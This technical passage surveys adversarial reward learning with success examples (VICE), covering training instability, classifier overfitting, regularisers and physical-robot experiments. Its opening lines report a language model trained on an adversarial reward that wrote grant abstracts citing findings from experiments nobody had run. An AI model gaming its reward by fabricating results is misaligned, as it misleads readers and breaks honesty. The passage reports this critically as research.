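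Success here means only that an abstract resembles the references. The generator is given only the title, yet its later abstracts report preliminary findings, as real proposals do, from experiments that nobody had carried out. An adversarial reward measures only whether an output matches the references, which is the same as getting the task right for multiplication but not for a grant proposal.

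## Controlled studies of unstable training and its remedies

The drops and recoveries that Bou and colleagues saw in their language models are common in adversarial training, because every update to the policy or the classifier changes what the other has to learn. Training can fail to converge even in a game where each player adjusts only one number.

### Two learners that circle each other

Suppose the success examples all lie at position 0 on a line and the agent is at position x. The classifier is a single number y, and it gives the agent a reward of −xy, so the agent gains by moving left whenever y is positive. Training the classifier lowers the reward at the agent's current position. The game is therefore

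min over x, max over y of xy

Its solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where the agent is on the examples and the classifier favours neither direction. If both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

x_new = x − 0.1y

y_new = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = 1.01 (x² + y²)

The distance from the solution is multiplied by √1.01 at every step, an increase of 0.5%, and grows by 64% in 100 steps. It grows because y lags behind the agent's position. While the agent is to the right of the examples, y keeps growing, so it is largest just as the agent reaches 0, and the agent overshoots to the left.

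VICE alternates its updates, so the classifier's step already uses the new x. This keeps x² + y² − 0.1xy constant, and the pair circles the solution without converging. A weak pull on the classifier towards indifference is enough to make the pair converge. With y_new = 0.95y + 0.1x and simultaneous steps, the distance to the solution shrinks by more than 85% in 100 steps.

VICE's results vary a lot between runs. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues gave off-policy VICE ten success images for each of three simulated tasks and ran it with five random seeds. It learned to push a mug onto a coaster in every run, but learned to open a cabinet door in only some. A version in which a person also labeled a few of the agent's states opened the door in nearly 100% of attempts across all five seeds, so having too few positive examples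 may have been part of the reason for the inconsistency.

Most controlled studies of the causes of unstable training use adversarial imitation from full demonstrations. Their positive examples cover the route as well as the goal, so some resemble what the agent does early on. A VICE classifier lacks such examples, so it should be even more prone to overconfidence.

### A value function that lags behind the reward

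Off-policy methods fit their value function partly to its own earlier estimates. For an agent that stays in one state, with a discount factor of 0.99, each update replaces the value V with r + 0.99V, where r is the reward. If retraining the classifier changes r, the resulting error in V shrinks by only 1% per update. It takes 69 updates to halve, and by then the classifier may have changed again.

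Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this problem with full demonstrations. Like the usual VICE implementation, theirs recomputes each stored transition's reward from the latest classifier, which removes old rewards but not the values already learned from them. They tried two standard ways of rescaling returns by running averages. Neither helped, and both made two simulated walking robots perform significantly worse. They attribute this to the averages still containing rewards from outdated classifiers and slowing the value function down when it has to change quickly.

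A good starting policy doesn't protect against this. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) started some agents with a policy already trained to copy the demonstrations. The policy usually got worse quickly because the value function and the classifier were still random. Overall, pretraining helped very little in most environments. When VICE is used to improve a pretrained robot policy, the value function and classifier probably need some training before they are used to update the policy.

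### A classifier that wins too early

*Self-Improving Robots* updates the classifier less often than once per step and the value networks several times per step. The reason given is that telling a photograph of a shelved book from one of a waving arm is much easier than shelving the book, so the classifier would otherwise saturate before the agent had learned anything.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when the classifier perfectly distinguishes the agent's frames from demonstration frames. Simulated robot arms learned from 100 human demonstrations per task, and the classifier received single images without actions, as in state-only VICE. In one experiment, they replaced the classifier with an oracle that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On a block-lifting task, the agent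 still earned about half the reward of their best method. With two irrelevant blocks added to the table, it learned nothing useful.

An agent whose own frames all earn 0 could still learn to lift a block because the replay buffer also held the demonstrations, with their rewards of 1. The value function could learn from them which actions lead to reward. Success photographs can't go into the buffer in this way because they contain no actions or next states, so a VICE agent with a perfect classifier would have nothing to learn from.

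### Memorised examples

The two irrelevant blocks exposed another failure. Żołna and colleagues found that an ordinary adversarial classifier reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. To check this, they recorded 25 more demonstrations that they left out of training. The classifier's output approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so it mistook expert behaviour for the agent's. When the researchers started the agent's episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, memorising those positions no longer helped the classifier, and the agent did much better.

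These experiments used full demonstrations, but the failure should also occur in VICE. A hundred demonstrations contain thousands of frames, whereas a person might supply only 80 photographs. Singh, Yang and colleagues say VICE usually needs many success examples because of overfitting.

### Irrelevant features and successes labelled as failures

A classifier can generalise well to new positives and still use the wrong features. Suppose someone photographs the mug on its coaster in the morning, with the robot's arm parked out of the way, and the robot practises in the afternoon. The light and the arm's position then separate the two sets of images at least as well as the mug does. The agent can learn to park its arm, which may be harmless. It can't change the light, so its images keep a low score however well it does the task. Żołna and colleagues also single out features the agent can't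 control as especially troublesome. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds that the policy may converge to states that correspond to no meaningful behaviour.

This gets worse as the agent improves, because the negatives then include its own successes. Suppose 60% of the agent's states show the finished task, and a training batch contains 256 positives and 256 negatives. About 154 of the negatives then show the finished task, so 37.5% of the batch's 410 images of the finished task are labeled "not success".

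We can also calculate how much a classifier gains by using irrelevant differences. If it relies only on whether the task is done, its lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.06 when 1% of the agent's states are successes, 1.06 at 60%, and 1.39 at 100%. A classifier that uses the afternoon light can reduce the loss to zero in each case. It therefore gains very little from the light at first, but much more once the robot can do the task. Żołna and colleagues describe the same shift from relevant to irrelevant features. This shift may explain why a policy that has learned a task can later lose the ability to do it.

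Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for wrong labels among the negatives. It assumes that a fixed share of the agent's states are successes and subtracts their expected contribution from the loss on the negatives.

Żołna and colleagues instead kept successes out of the negatives by ending episodes early. Their automatic rule stops an episode once the classifier's score has been above its running median for that episode for ten steps in a row. They compared this rule with stopping on the true reward and stopping after a fixed 50 steps. The tasks were lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube. Stopping on the true reward worked best. The automatic rule reached human performance on all three tasks, while the fixed limit didn't suit every task. VICE could use the automatic rule unchanged, since the rule needs only the classifier's score.

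TRAIL deals with irrelevant features directly by training the classifier to be unable to tell some images apart. It takes the first ten frames of demonstrations and of the agent's episodes. Almost nothing has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the classifier distinguishes them with at least 50% accuracy, TRAIL reverses the training loss on those frames so that the classifier unlearns the difference. On the two tasks tested, using 1 to 20 frames worked well, and results got gradually worse with more.

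TRAIL reached expert-level performance on all four of the main tasks. Ordinary adversarial imitation failed, and early stopping alone always did worse than TRAIL. An agent trained on the true success signal, with the demonstrations in its buffer, solved only one task. When the researchers changed the gripper's colour between the demonstrations and the agent's training, early stopping alone got worse at lifting, but TRAIL still solved the task.

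They also tested data augmentation, which here means randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colour of the images, cropping and rotating them, and adding noise. The table gives the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200:

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | Early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
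| Lifting, two extra blocks | Early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lifting, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

On the cluttered table, neither TRAIL nor augmentation was enough alone. Augmentation makes individual images harder to memorise, but it doesn't remove consistent differences, which requires some knowledge of what is irrelevant.

A set of success photographs has no early frames, but TRAIL worked about as well when its comparison images came from a random policy run in both settings. A VICE user could do something similar by photographing the unfinished task in the same session as the finished one. The extra photographs would let the classifier distinguish features of the session from features of the task.

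### Collapse onto one kind of success

Image generators trained adversarially often produce only a few of the kinds of image in their training set, a failure known as mode collapse. A robot could fail in the same way because its policy and classifier keep adapting to each other. In the coaster example, a policy that always goes left makes the right coaster far more rewarding. If the policy then switches completely to the right, the left coaster becomes more rewarding, and the policy may alternate between them without ever learning the 80/20 split.

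There is little evidence on how often this happens with success examples. *REBOOT* lists mode collapse among the common problems of methods like VICE, but the robot in Singh, Yang and colleagues' book-shelving task learned to use different slots depending on where its arm started, usually the nearest. For most robot tasks, a policy that settled on one kind of success would do no harm, as long as it kept to that kind.

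### Mixup

The usual defence against an overconfident classifier is to make its output change gradually. Mixup does this by training on blends of images. Take two training images s_i and s_j with labels y_i and y_j, where 1 means a success example and 0 a state from the agent. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1 and train on

s̃ = λ s_i + (1 − λ) s_j

ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1 every value is equally likely, and a larger α makes values near one half more common. For a blend of 30% success image and 70% agent image, the label is 0.3 and the best log-odds are log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such intermediate cases, so its output can jump from one extreme to the other.

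Singh, Yang and colleagues compared VICE and their other methods with and without mixup at α = 1. Mixup helped greatly with opening the door and picking up a ball, and slightly hurt pushing a mug. They give no figures, but the comparison is one of the few tests of a regulariser on actual success examples. The mixed result suggests that mixup should be tuned for each task.

Blending can produce impossible states, which limits its use for reward shaping. Averaging two photographs of a mug gives an image of two faint mugs rather than a state between the two. When the inputs are coordinates, the blend is the midpoint between two positions, but that point may lie inside a wall. This is consistent with the mazes of Li and colleagues, where VICE got stuck behind a wall.

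### Limits on steepness

One can also restrict the classifier's slope directly. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if

|f(s) − f(s')| ≤ K · ‖s − s'‖

for any two inputs, so its output can change by at most K per unit of distance. On the five-state chain, a limit of 2 per state would forbid the jump in log-odds from −20 to 1.61 at the goal, but still allow the steady rise from −7 to 1.

A gradient penalty enforces the limit approximately, by adding a term to the classifier's loss:

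w · E[ ( ‖∇D(s,a)‖ − k )² ]

Here w is the penalty weight and k is the target steepness, usually 1. The average typically runs over random points on the lines between positives and negatives. Spectral normalisation instead rescales each layer of the network so that the layer can't stretch distances.

Blondé and colleagues tested both on six simulated tasks, from balancing a double pendulum to running with a humanoid body. They used up to ten demonstrations, kept only every 20th step of each, and ran every variant with five base seeds. Without a gradient penalty, the off-policy agent collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly and adding random noise to the positive labels helped much more, but even with both, the agent performed far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to expert performance, and adding noisy labels made hardly any difference.

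The penalty mattered much less for on-policy agents, which reached peak performance without it and, on two of the five tasks, got there sooner. Blondé and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the value function. An overfitted classifier gives a reward with narrow peaks at the expert's states. An on-policy learner that sums rewards over whole episodes averages these peaks out, but a value function that learns from its own estimates develops similar peaks, and the policy overfits to them. If this is right, the original VICE, with its on-policy updates, needed regularisation less than the off-policy versions that robots use.

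In 2018, Peng and colleagues proposed another way to limit the classifier in adversarial imitation, called an information bottleneck. The classifier must first compress each input into a noisy code, and a penalty keeps the average amount of information in that code below a set level. The code is then less likely to retain fine details of a photograph. Blondé and colleagues left this method out of their comparison, partly because other researchers had shown that it amounts to smoothing the labels.

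Żołna and colleagues object to all such general-purpose limits because a heavily restricted classifier will keep whatever feature is simplest to detect, which may be the light in a photograph rather than the position of a mug. In their trial, spectral normalisation did slightly better than plain adversarial imitation but still failed with extra blocks on the table. Regularisation helps against memorising, but a smooth classifier can detect a consistent difference in lighting as easily as any other classifier can.

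### The comparison of half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues tested which of these choices matter when everything else can vary too. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable settings and trained over 500,000 agents with randomly drawn combinations. The ten tasks covered running, walking and manipulation with a simulated hand. Each came with 11 demonstrations, again reduced to every 20th step. For each setting, they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly the result to expect from the best of 13 random combinations.

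Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty was only slightly behind, as were two standard techniques that researchers had rarely used in adversarial imitation: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay is similar to the pull on y that made the simple game settle. On the four easiest tasks, agents performed excellently without any explicit regulariser.

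This seems to contradict Blondé and colleagues, who found that their agent learned almost nothing on such tasks without a gradient penalty. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Classifiers without internal regularisation did best at a rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. A classifier that learns so slowly can hardly form sharp peaks. Blondé and colleagues fixed most of their settings, while Orsini and colleagues searched over them. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit steepness indirectly. Both results fit the view that the classifier has to be smooth or learn slowly, and that several methods can achieve this.

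Building log π(a|s) into the classifier, as the original VICE and its first off-policy version do, significantly hurt performance, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic, the algorithm Singh, Yang and colleagues used. Old actions in the buffer are a likely cause. Leaving actions out of the classifier altogether reduced performance very little, so both findings favour the state-only version. Drawing the negatives from as large a buffer as possible worked best, even though this departs from the theory.

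Some results depended on whether the demonstrations came from a trained agent or from humans. Eight of the ten tasks used a trained agent's demonstrations, and the other two, opening a door and hammering a nail, used human ones. With human data, classifiers needed more regularisation, smaller networks and lower learning rates. Positive-unlabelled learning did better than spectral normalisation on these two tasks, although it was not among the best methods overall. The best reward changed from the log-odds to −log(1 − D). Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the agent couldn't match the human demonstrations exactly, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite in that case.

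An agent can't match a set of success photographs exactly either, so the same argument might favour −log(1 − D) for VICE. But this reward is nearly flat far from the goal, which is a bigger problem for VICE than for methods whose positive examples cover the whole route. The advice to regularise human data more strongly applies more readily to VICE, because people also take the success photographs.

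*Self-Improving Robots* tested a learned reward closer to VICE's, with the last few states of each demonstration as positives. It combined spectral normalisation, mixup and random crops of the images. On two simulated tasks, agents trained with this reward performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Copying the demonstrations and replaying them more often sometimes hurt the final result under the true reward, but mattered more under the learned reward. The paper attributes this to the learned reward being noisier. Part of the stability therefore came from the demonstrations, which a user with only photographs doesn't have.

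### Stabilisers from control theory

Engineers have long added corrections to machines that would otherwise oscillate. In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to adversarial imitation from full demonstrations. They model training with differential equations for the classifier's outputs and the policy's action probabilities, and ask whether training can come to rest at the desired point, where the policy equals the expert's and the classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere.

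A theorem shows that GAIL's training can't settle at the desired point, where the policy matches the expert, if the policy has an entropy bonus. At that point the classifier stops changing, but the bonus still pushes the policy towards more random actions. If an expert makes a single choice between two actions, for example, and picks them 80% and 20% of the time, the policy settles at about 76% and 24% with a perfect classifier, GAIL's reward and an entropy weight of 0.1. The theorem therefore shows that training either settles on the wrong policy or never settles, but it doesn't show that training must oscillate.

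Luo and colleagues add two corrections. One changes the classifier's output at a rate of −k(D − 1/2), which pulls it towards 1/2 just as the factor of 0.95 pulled y towards 0. The other cancels the leftover push on the policy. They prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the desired point, but the proof covers only a simplified setting with one-step episodes. The policy's correction also depends on the expert's action probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. Their practical method adds a regularisation term to the training objective. In results averaged over five seeds on five simulated tasks, with four demonstrations per task, this method sped up learning, reduced the swings in performance and matched the expert more closely.

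In VICE, the classifier should ideally output 0 for states on the way to the goal, so 1/2 everywhere is the wrong target. Pushing its outputs strongly towards 1/2 would raise the scores of these states and give the agent less reason to finish the task, though a weak push might still help against saturation.

### What recent work adds

The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues still presents adversarial training as a main way of learning rewards from demonstrations. The 2026 papers on simulated robots and language models change the information available to the classifier more than its smoothness. Tsao and colleagues keep the agent's successes out of the classifier's negative examples, which requires a label for every episode. Bou and colleagues start with a pretrained judge, which doesn't have to learn from scratch what a sensible answer looks like, but their training on grant abstracts was still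 unstable.

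## Experiments on physical robots

In simulation, the original VICE took about 10 million steps to learn to push a cylinder. The arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* made 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes, a pace at which 10 million would take about 100 days. Singh, Yang and colleagues cut training to a few hours by making VICE off-policy, so it could reuse stored data. They also reduced the number of photographs of success it needed. VICE receives all of these before training starts, and it had sometimes needed several thousand to avoid overfitting. On the physical arm, they used 80 per task and let the robot query a person during training.

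### Asking about the highest-scoring state

At fixed intervals, the robot shows a person one image from its recent practice, and the person says whether the task is done. Researchers call these questions active queries because the learner chooses what to ask about. The robot chooses the image that its classifier has scored highest since the last query.

Active learning often queries the state the classifier is least sure about, with a score near 0.5. Singh, Yang and colleagues found that this didn't work very well. Labeling such a state makes the classifier more accurate near its boundary, but the agent looks for the highest scores and will exploit any that are wrong. Failures are also easy to find, so a query is most useful for a state that might be a success.

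Two methods combine the queries with different kinds of classifier. Reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ) starts from an ordinary trained classifier and adds every answer to its training data, as a positive or a negative. VICE-RAQ adds the queries to VICE, and an image joins the positives only if the person says yes. A no changes nothing, because VICE already treats every state the robot visits as a negative.

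The argument about wrong high scores therefore applies only to RAQ. In VICE-RAQ, the queries collect more success examples from images the robot's own camera takes during practice. A confirmed image also stays in the replay buffer as a negative, but this barely lowers its score. If the first confirmation comes late in a run of 6,200 steps that began with 80 success photographs, the image makes up 1/81 of the positives and 1/6,200 of the negatives, so the ideal classifier scores it 0.99.

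Singh, Yang and colleagues first compared the methods in simulation, on a seven-joint arm whose only input was a 48-by-48-pixel image. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, pull a cabinet door open by 45 degrees, or pick up a tennis ball and hold it 20 cm above the table. When queries were used, the robot asked about one image every 25,000 steps for the mug, 10,000 for the door and 1,000 for the ball.

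VICE alone was reliable at pushing but not at opening the door, and adding the queries (VICE-RAQ) made it reliable at both. VICE-RAQ also did much better than VICE or RAQ on the ball task. RAQ learned pushing and door opening in only some of its five runs each. Agents trained with the fixed classifier or the true success signal also learned pushing in some runs, but failed in most runs on the other two tasks. The results for the true signal agree with Fu and colleagues' comparison, though here too the agent using it had no exploration bonus.

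### Pushing, draping and shelving with a real arm

The physical tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth smoothly over a box, and put a book into any of several empty slots on a shelf. The seven-joint Sawyer arm saw only a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. It made a query every 250 steps when pushing or shelving and every 500 when draping, so the person labelled at most 0.4% of the states it visited. Each success rate comes from ten trials of the trained policy:

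| Task | Queries | Training time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book placing | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Only VICE-RAQ learned all three tasks, and the fixed classifier learned none. Singh, Yang and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for draping, equal to minus the gripper's distance from a target position. The gripper moved straight to the target, but the cloth was not draped over the box. The robot had no camera input in this test, so the policy's input changed as well as its reward.

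Ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty about a policy's success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 69% has a one in 40 chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so the 95% confidence interval for ten successes out of ten runs from 69% to 100%. For six out of ten, it runs from 26% to 88%. The improvement on book placing from 60% to 100% could therefore be much smaller than it looks, or even due to chance. The two trained policies clearly differ on pushing, where VICE alone never succeeded.

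It is harder to tell whether the two methods differ, because each figure appears to come from a single training run. If two equally good methods each learn a task in half of their runs, comparing one run of each will show one success and one failure half the time. Only repeated runs can rule out chance, and each takes hours of robot time. The best evidence that the queries help is that VICE-RAQ also did best in simulation, where each method had five runs.

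VICE's failure at physical pushing is surprising, since it solved the simulated version with every seed from only ten images. A likely reason is that success photographs taken beforehand may differ from the robot's later practice images in lighting and other details, whereas a simulator renders both in the same way. A few confirmed successes from the robot's own practice would reduce that difference. Singh, Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

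They consider the queries a limitation, because answering about 50 per run is still a burden. They also train the classifier from scratch for each task, although learning to shelve one object should help with shelving another.

### Practising without resets

Someone also had to put the mug back after each attempt. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues tried to remove this work too, so that a person would only have to supply success images at the start. They used the D'Claw, a robotic hand with three fingers of three joints each.

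They first studied the problem in simulation, where the hand had to move and turn a three-pronged object to a target pose. They varied the input, the reward and whether the simulator reset the object between attempts. The table gives the approximate number of steps before the object was, on average, close to its target during training, for example 2 cm and 12 degrees away. Each figure covers three seeds:

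| Input | Reward | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | VICE | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Exact positions | True reward | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Images | VICE | Not reached | Not reached |
| Images | True reward | 800,000 | Not reached |

The true reward here rose steadily as the object approached its target, which makes it a much stronger baseline than the true yes-or-no success signals that VICE had outperformed elsewhere. Given exact positions, VICE needed 2 to 3.5 times as many steps as training on the true reward. With images and no resets, even training on the true reward failed, so a better classifier alone would not have solved the problem.

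The table also overstates how well the runs without resets worked. When Zhu, Yu and colleagues tested the policies from those runs from a range of starting positions, the policies performed very poorly, even with exact positions as input. Once the object is near the target, nothing moves it away again, so the robot gets little practice at bringing it there from elsewhere. Under VICE, the classifier's negatives should also become concentrated near the goal, which would lower the reward there.

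Their remedy was a second policy, the perturbation controller, which takes over for a fixed number of steps after each attempt. It is rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar states, as measured by random network distillation, so it keeps moving the object somewhere new. Earlier systems had instead trained a second policy to return to one chosen starting state. Zhu, Yu and colleagues argue that this narrows the range of starting positions when it should be widened. In their pseudocode, the main policy also receives a novelty bonus on top of the VICE reward, so some of the benefit may come from that bonus.

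To make images easier to learn from, the researchers added an encoder that compresses each image into at most a few dozen numbers. They trained it to reconstruct images of randomly sampled states and then froze it. The full system, R3L, did best across three simulated tasks with ten seeds each. Versions without the encoder or the perturbation controller could still learn the easier tasks, but repositioning the free object required both. The performance of the alternative with chosen starting states varied widely with the choice of states.

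The experiments on the physical hand used R3L without the image encoder, so they test only the perturbation controller. The hand had to turn a valve to within 15 degrees of a target angle, or slide four beads along a rod to within 2 cm of their target positions. Each task used 200 success images, which took less than an hour to collect. R3L's policies succeeded from nearly all starting positions, while VICE without the perturbation controller failed from most. The test used only eight starting positions per task, and one of those was already the goal.

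The published training times conflict. The caption of the main results gives 17 hours for the valve and 5 for the beads, but the detailed results in the appendix suggest the reverse. The appendix also reports that the bead policy was above 80% success at around 20 hours, which fits the 17-hour figure better. In either case, the robot practised unattended for many hours, which was not possible with VICE-RAQ because it required a person to answer queries.

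### VICE inside larger systems

Looking for unfamiliar states works less well in a large workspace, where the robot can drift far from anything useful. *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEDAL++, which replaces the perturbation controller with a policy that undoes the task. The robot alternates between this policy and the one that does the task, and each has its own adversarial classifier. The task policy's classifier is VICE, with the last 20 frames of each demonstration as positives. The undoing policy's classifier uses the earlier frames, so that policy brings the scene back to states that a person passed through on the way to success.

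The user therefore has to supply demonstrations, 50 of the task and 50 of undoing it. A Franka arm then practised for 10 to 30 hours per task. A person reset the scene regularly for the first half hour and about once an hour after that, although the robot also ran alone for several hours at a time. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues gave the classifiers only the view from the wrist camera, which they found regularised them further. Over 50 trials per task, they compared the result with a policy that simply copied the demonstrations:

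| Task | Copying | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a peg | 4% | 52% |

Most of these gains are too large to be explained by chance variation in the trials. After practice, the robot tried again when it missed the cloth, while the copying policy often carried on as if it had grasped the cloth. The success rates are probably a little high for both methods, because each comes from the best of several saved versions of the policy. If ten versions each had a true success rate of 50% and were tested in 50 trials, the best score would average about 61%.

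The comparison doesn't show how much VICE contributed, because MEDAL++ also differs from the copying policy in its practice, value functions and reuse of demonstrations, as well as its learned reward. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true one only in simulation, where the two gave similar results. The experiment on the physical arm shows that VICE's reward was good enough to learn from.

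In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues used a four-fingered hand with 16 joints to turn objects in its palm, and gave VICE 400 success images per task. To collect the images, they placed the object in the palm in the desired pose, closed the fingers and let the hand make small random movements, which gave 25 slightly different images each time. They describe mixup and a gradient penalty as essential for keeping VICE stable. A separate policy, trained on demonstrations, picked up the object whenever the hand dropped it.

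The main idea of *REBOOT* is to start the replay buffer with data from earlier tasks. A classifier for the new task would give nearly all of that data low rewards, so Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues scored data from other objects with the classifier from the task it was collected for, and left those rewards unchanged. The current VICE classifier assigns rewards to new data and to old data from the same object. The value function therefore learns from both kinds of reward, and past success at turning a pipe counts as good experience for learning to turn a football.

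This roughly halved the training time. The hand turned a three-pronged object to within 5 degrees of its target in 80% of attempts after about 6 hours, compared with more than 10 hours from scratch. For a T-shaped pipe, it reached 60% after 6 hours, compared with 13 from scratch. For a toy football, it reached 30% after 5 hours, compared with 20% after at least 16 hours from scratch. The football's low score may have little to do with the reward, since the pick-up policy retrieved it only 37% of the time, which gave the hand less practice.

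Part of the speed-up may also come from differences in training. According to the appendix, the policy trained from scratch on the three-pronged object made one learning update per step, whereas *REBOOT* makes four. That policy also learned a different target pose. Further tests on the same object support the main idea more directly. Doubling the old data from 30,000 to 60,000 steps made learning considerably faster, and starting from the old data worked better than starting from the old policy.

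### Current systems mostly freeze the classifier

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package for training physical robots that includes a ready-made version of VICE. Users can choose between VICE, a hand-written reward formula and an ordinary success classifier. The paper presents VICE as a way to counter exploitation of the reward without having to collect negative examples.

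Luo and colleagues didn't use VICE in their own experiments, however. For inserting a component into a circuit board, they used a reward based on the gripper's position, which works because the gripper holds the component firmly. For routing a cable and moving an object between bins, they used ordinary classifiers, but they don't explain why. With 20 demonstrations per task and 20 to 105 minutes of training, the robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

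HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, also trains its classifier before the robot starts to practise. The classifier typically exceeds 95% accuracy on test data, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues use this simple reward because shaping is specific to each task, slow to design, and not feasible for some complex tasks. They found that a yes-or-no reward worked well across tasks when combined with demonstrations and human corrections. If the classifier is right, this reward also makes the agent maximise its chance of success, without the complications of averaging log-probabilities.

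The demonstrations and corrections take the place of reward shaping. Luo and colleagues tested this on three tasks: inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard with two arms, and flipping an object in a pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on the flipping task. With the usual 20 to 30 demonstrations plus corrections, it reached 100% on all three. They did not test whether VICE could have helped the robot that had no demonstrations or corrections.

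Johannsmeier and Narang use the same method in PAKT, published in September 2026, for four insertion tasks that include parts of a data-centre computer. They trained a separate classifier for each task, since success looks different in each, with about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives. They then froze the classifiers instead of training them further against the policy. To prevent false rewards, they collected negatives that look almost like success, such as a part only halfway in, a part sitting crookedly, or a memory card touching the wrong slot. They report that these difficult negatives make the reward considerably more reliable.

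The threshold of 0.85 gives some further protection because a moderately high score brings no reward, but it would not combine well with VICE. A score of 0.85 means odds of 0.85/0.15 = 5.7. If every success photograph shows the finished task, an ideal VICE classifier's odds fall below 5.7 once more than 1/5.7, or 18%, of the agent's states show the finished task. A robot that held the part in place would then lose its reward for succeeding. Ending each episode at the first success reduces this problem by keeping that share low.

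The demonstrations and corrections probably help to prevent exploitation too, although neither paper tests this. They keep the robot near familiar states, and they supply half of each training batch, so the policy continues to learn from real successes. An operator also watches the robot and would notice if it started collecting rewards for a part that wasn't in its slot. A VICE robot practising alone overnight has none of these safeguards, so the success of frozen classifiers in HIL-SERL and PAKT doesn't contradict their failure in the experiments of Singh, Yang and colleagues.

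Other recent systems do update their classifiers, but with a person's help. EvoHIL uses an operator's confirmations of success, and in the physical trials of Tsao and colleagues a person labelled every episode. Both avoid VICE's problem of counting the robot's successes as failures, but they require human time. HIL-SERL learned most of its tasks in 1 to 2.5 hours with someone present, while R3L took much longer but needed nobody after the first hour. For a factory that needs a reliable insertion policy within hours, training with someone present is probably the better choice.

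None of these papers compares VICE with a carefully built frozen classifier on the same physical robot with everything else fixed. PAKT shows what such a comparison could look like, though it tests a different component. Johannsmeier and Narang ran HIL-SERL alone, then added their new motion controller, and then added a new way for the operator to guide the arm by hand. This let them attribute most of the faster task completion to the controller, and a further 34% to 64% reduction in interventions to the hand guidance. One operator, who knew which system was running, ran all the tests, and only the memory-card task had more than one training run.

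That task also allows a rough check on HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues reported 100 successes in 100 trials of inserting a memory card. When Johannsmeier and Narang trained HIL-SERL on their own version of the task, it averaged 88% over five training runs. A policy with a true success rate of 88% would succeed in 100 consecutive trials about three times in a million, so luck in the trials can't explain the difference, which must come from the training run, the operator, the classifier or the equipment. The 12-point gap is nearly as large as PAKT's biggest improvement in success rate over HIL-SERL, which was 14 points on a power connector insertion task with one training run per method.
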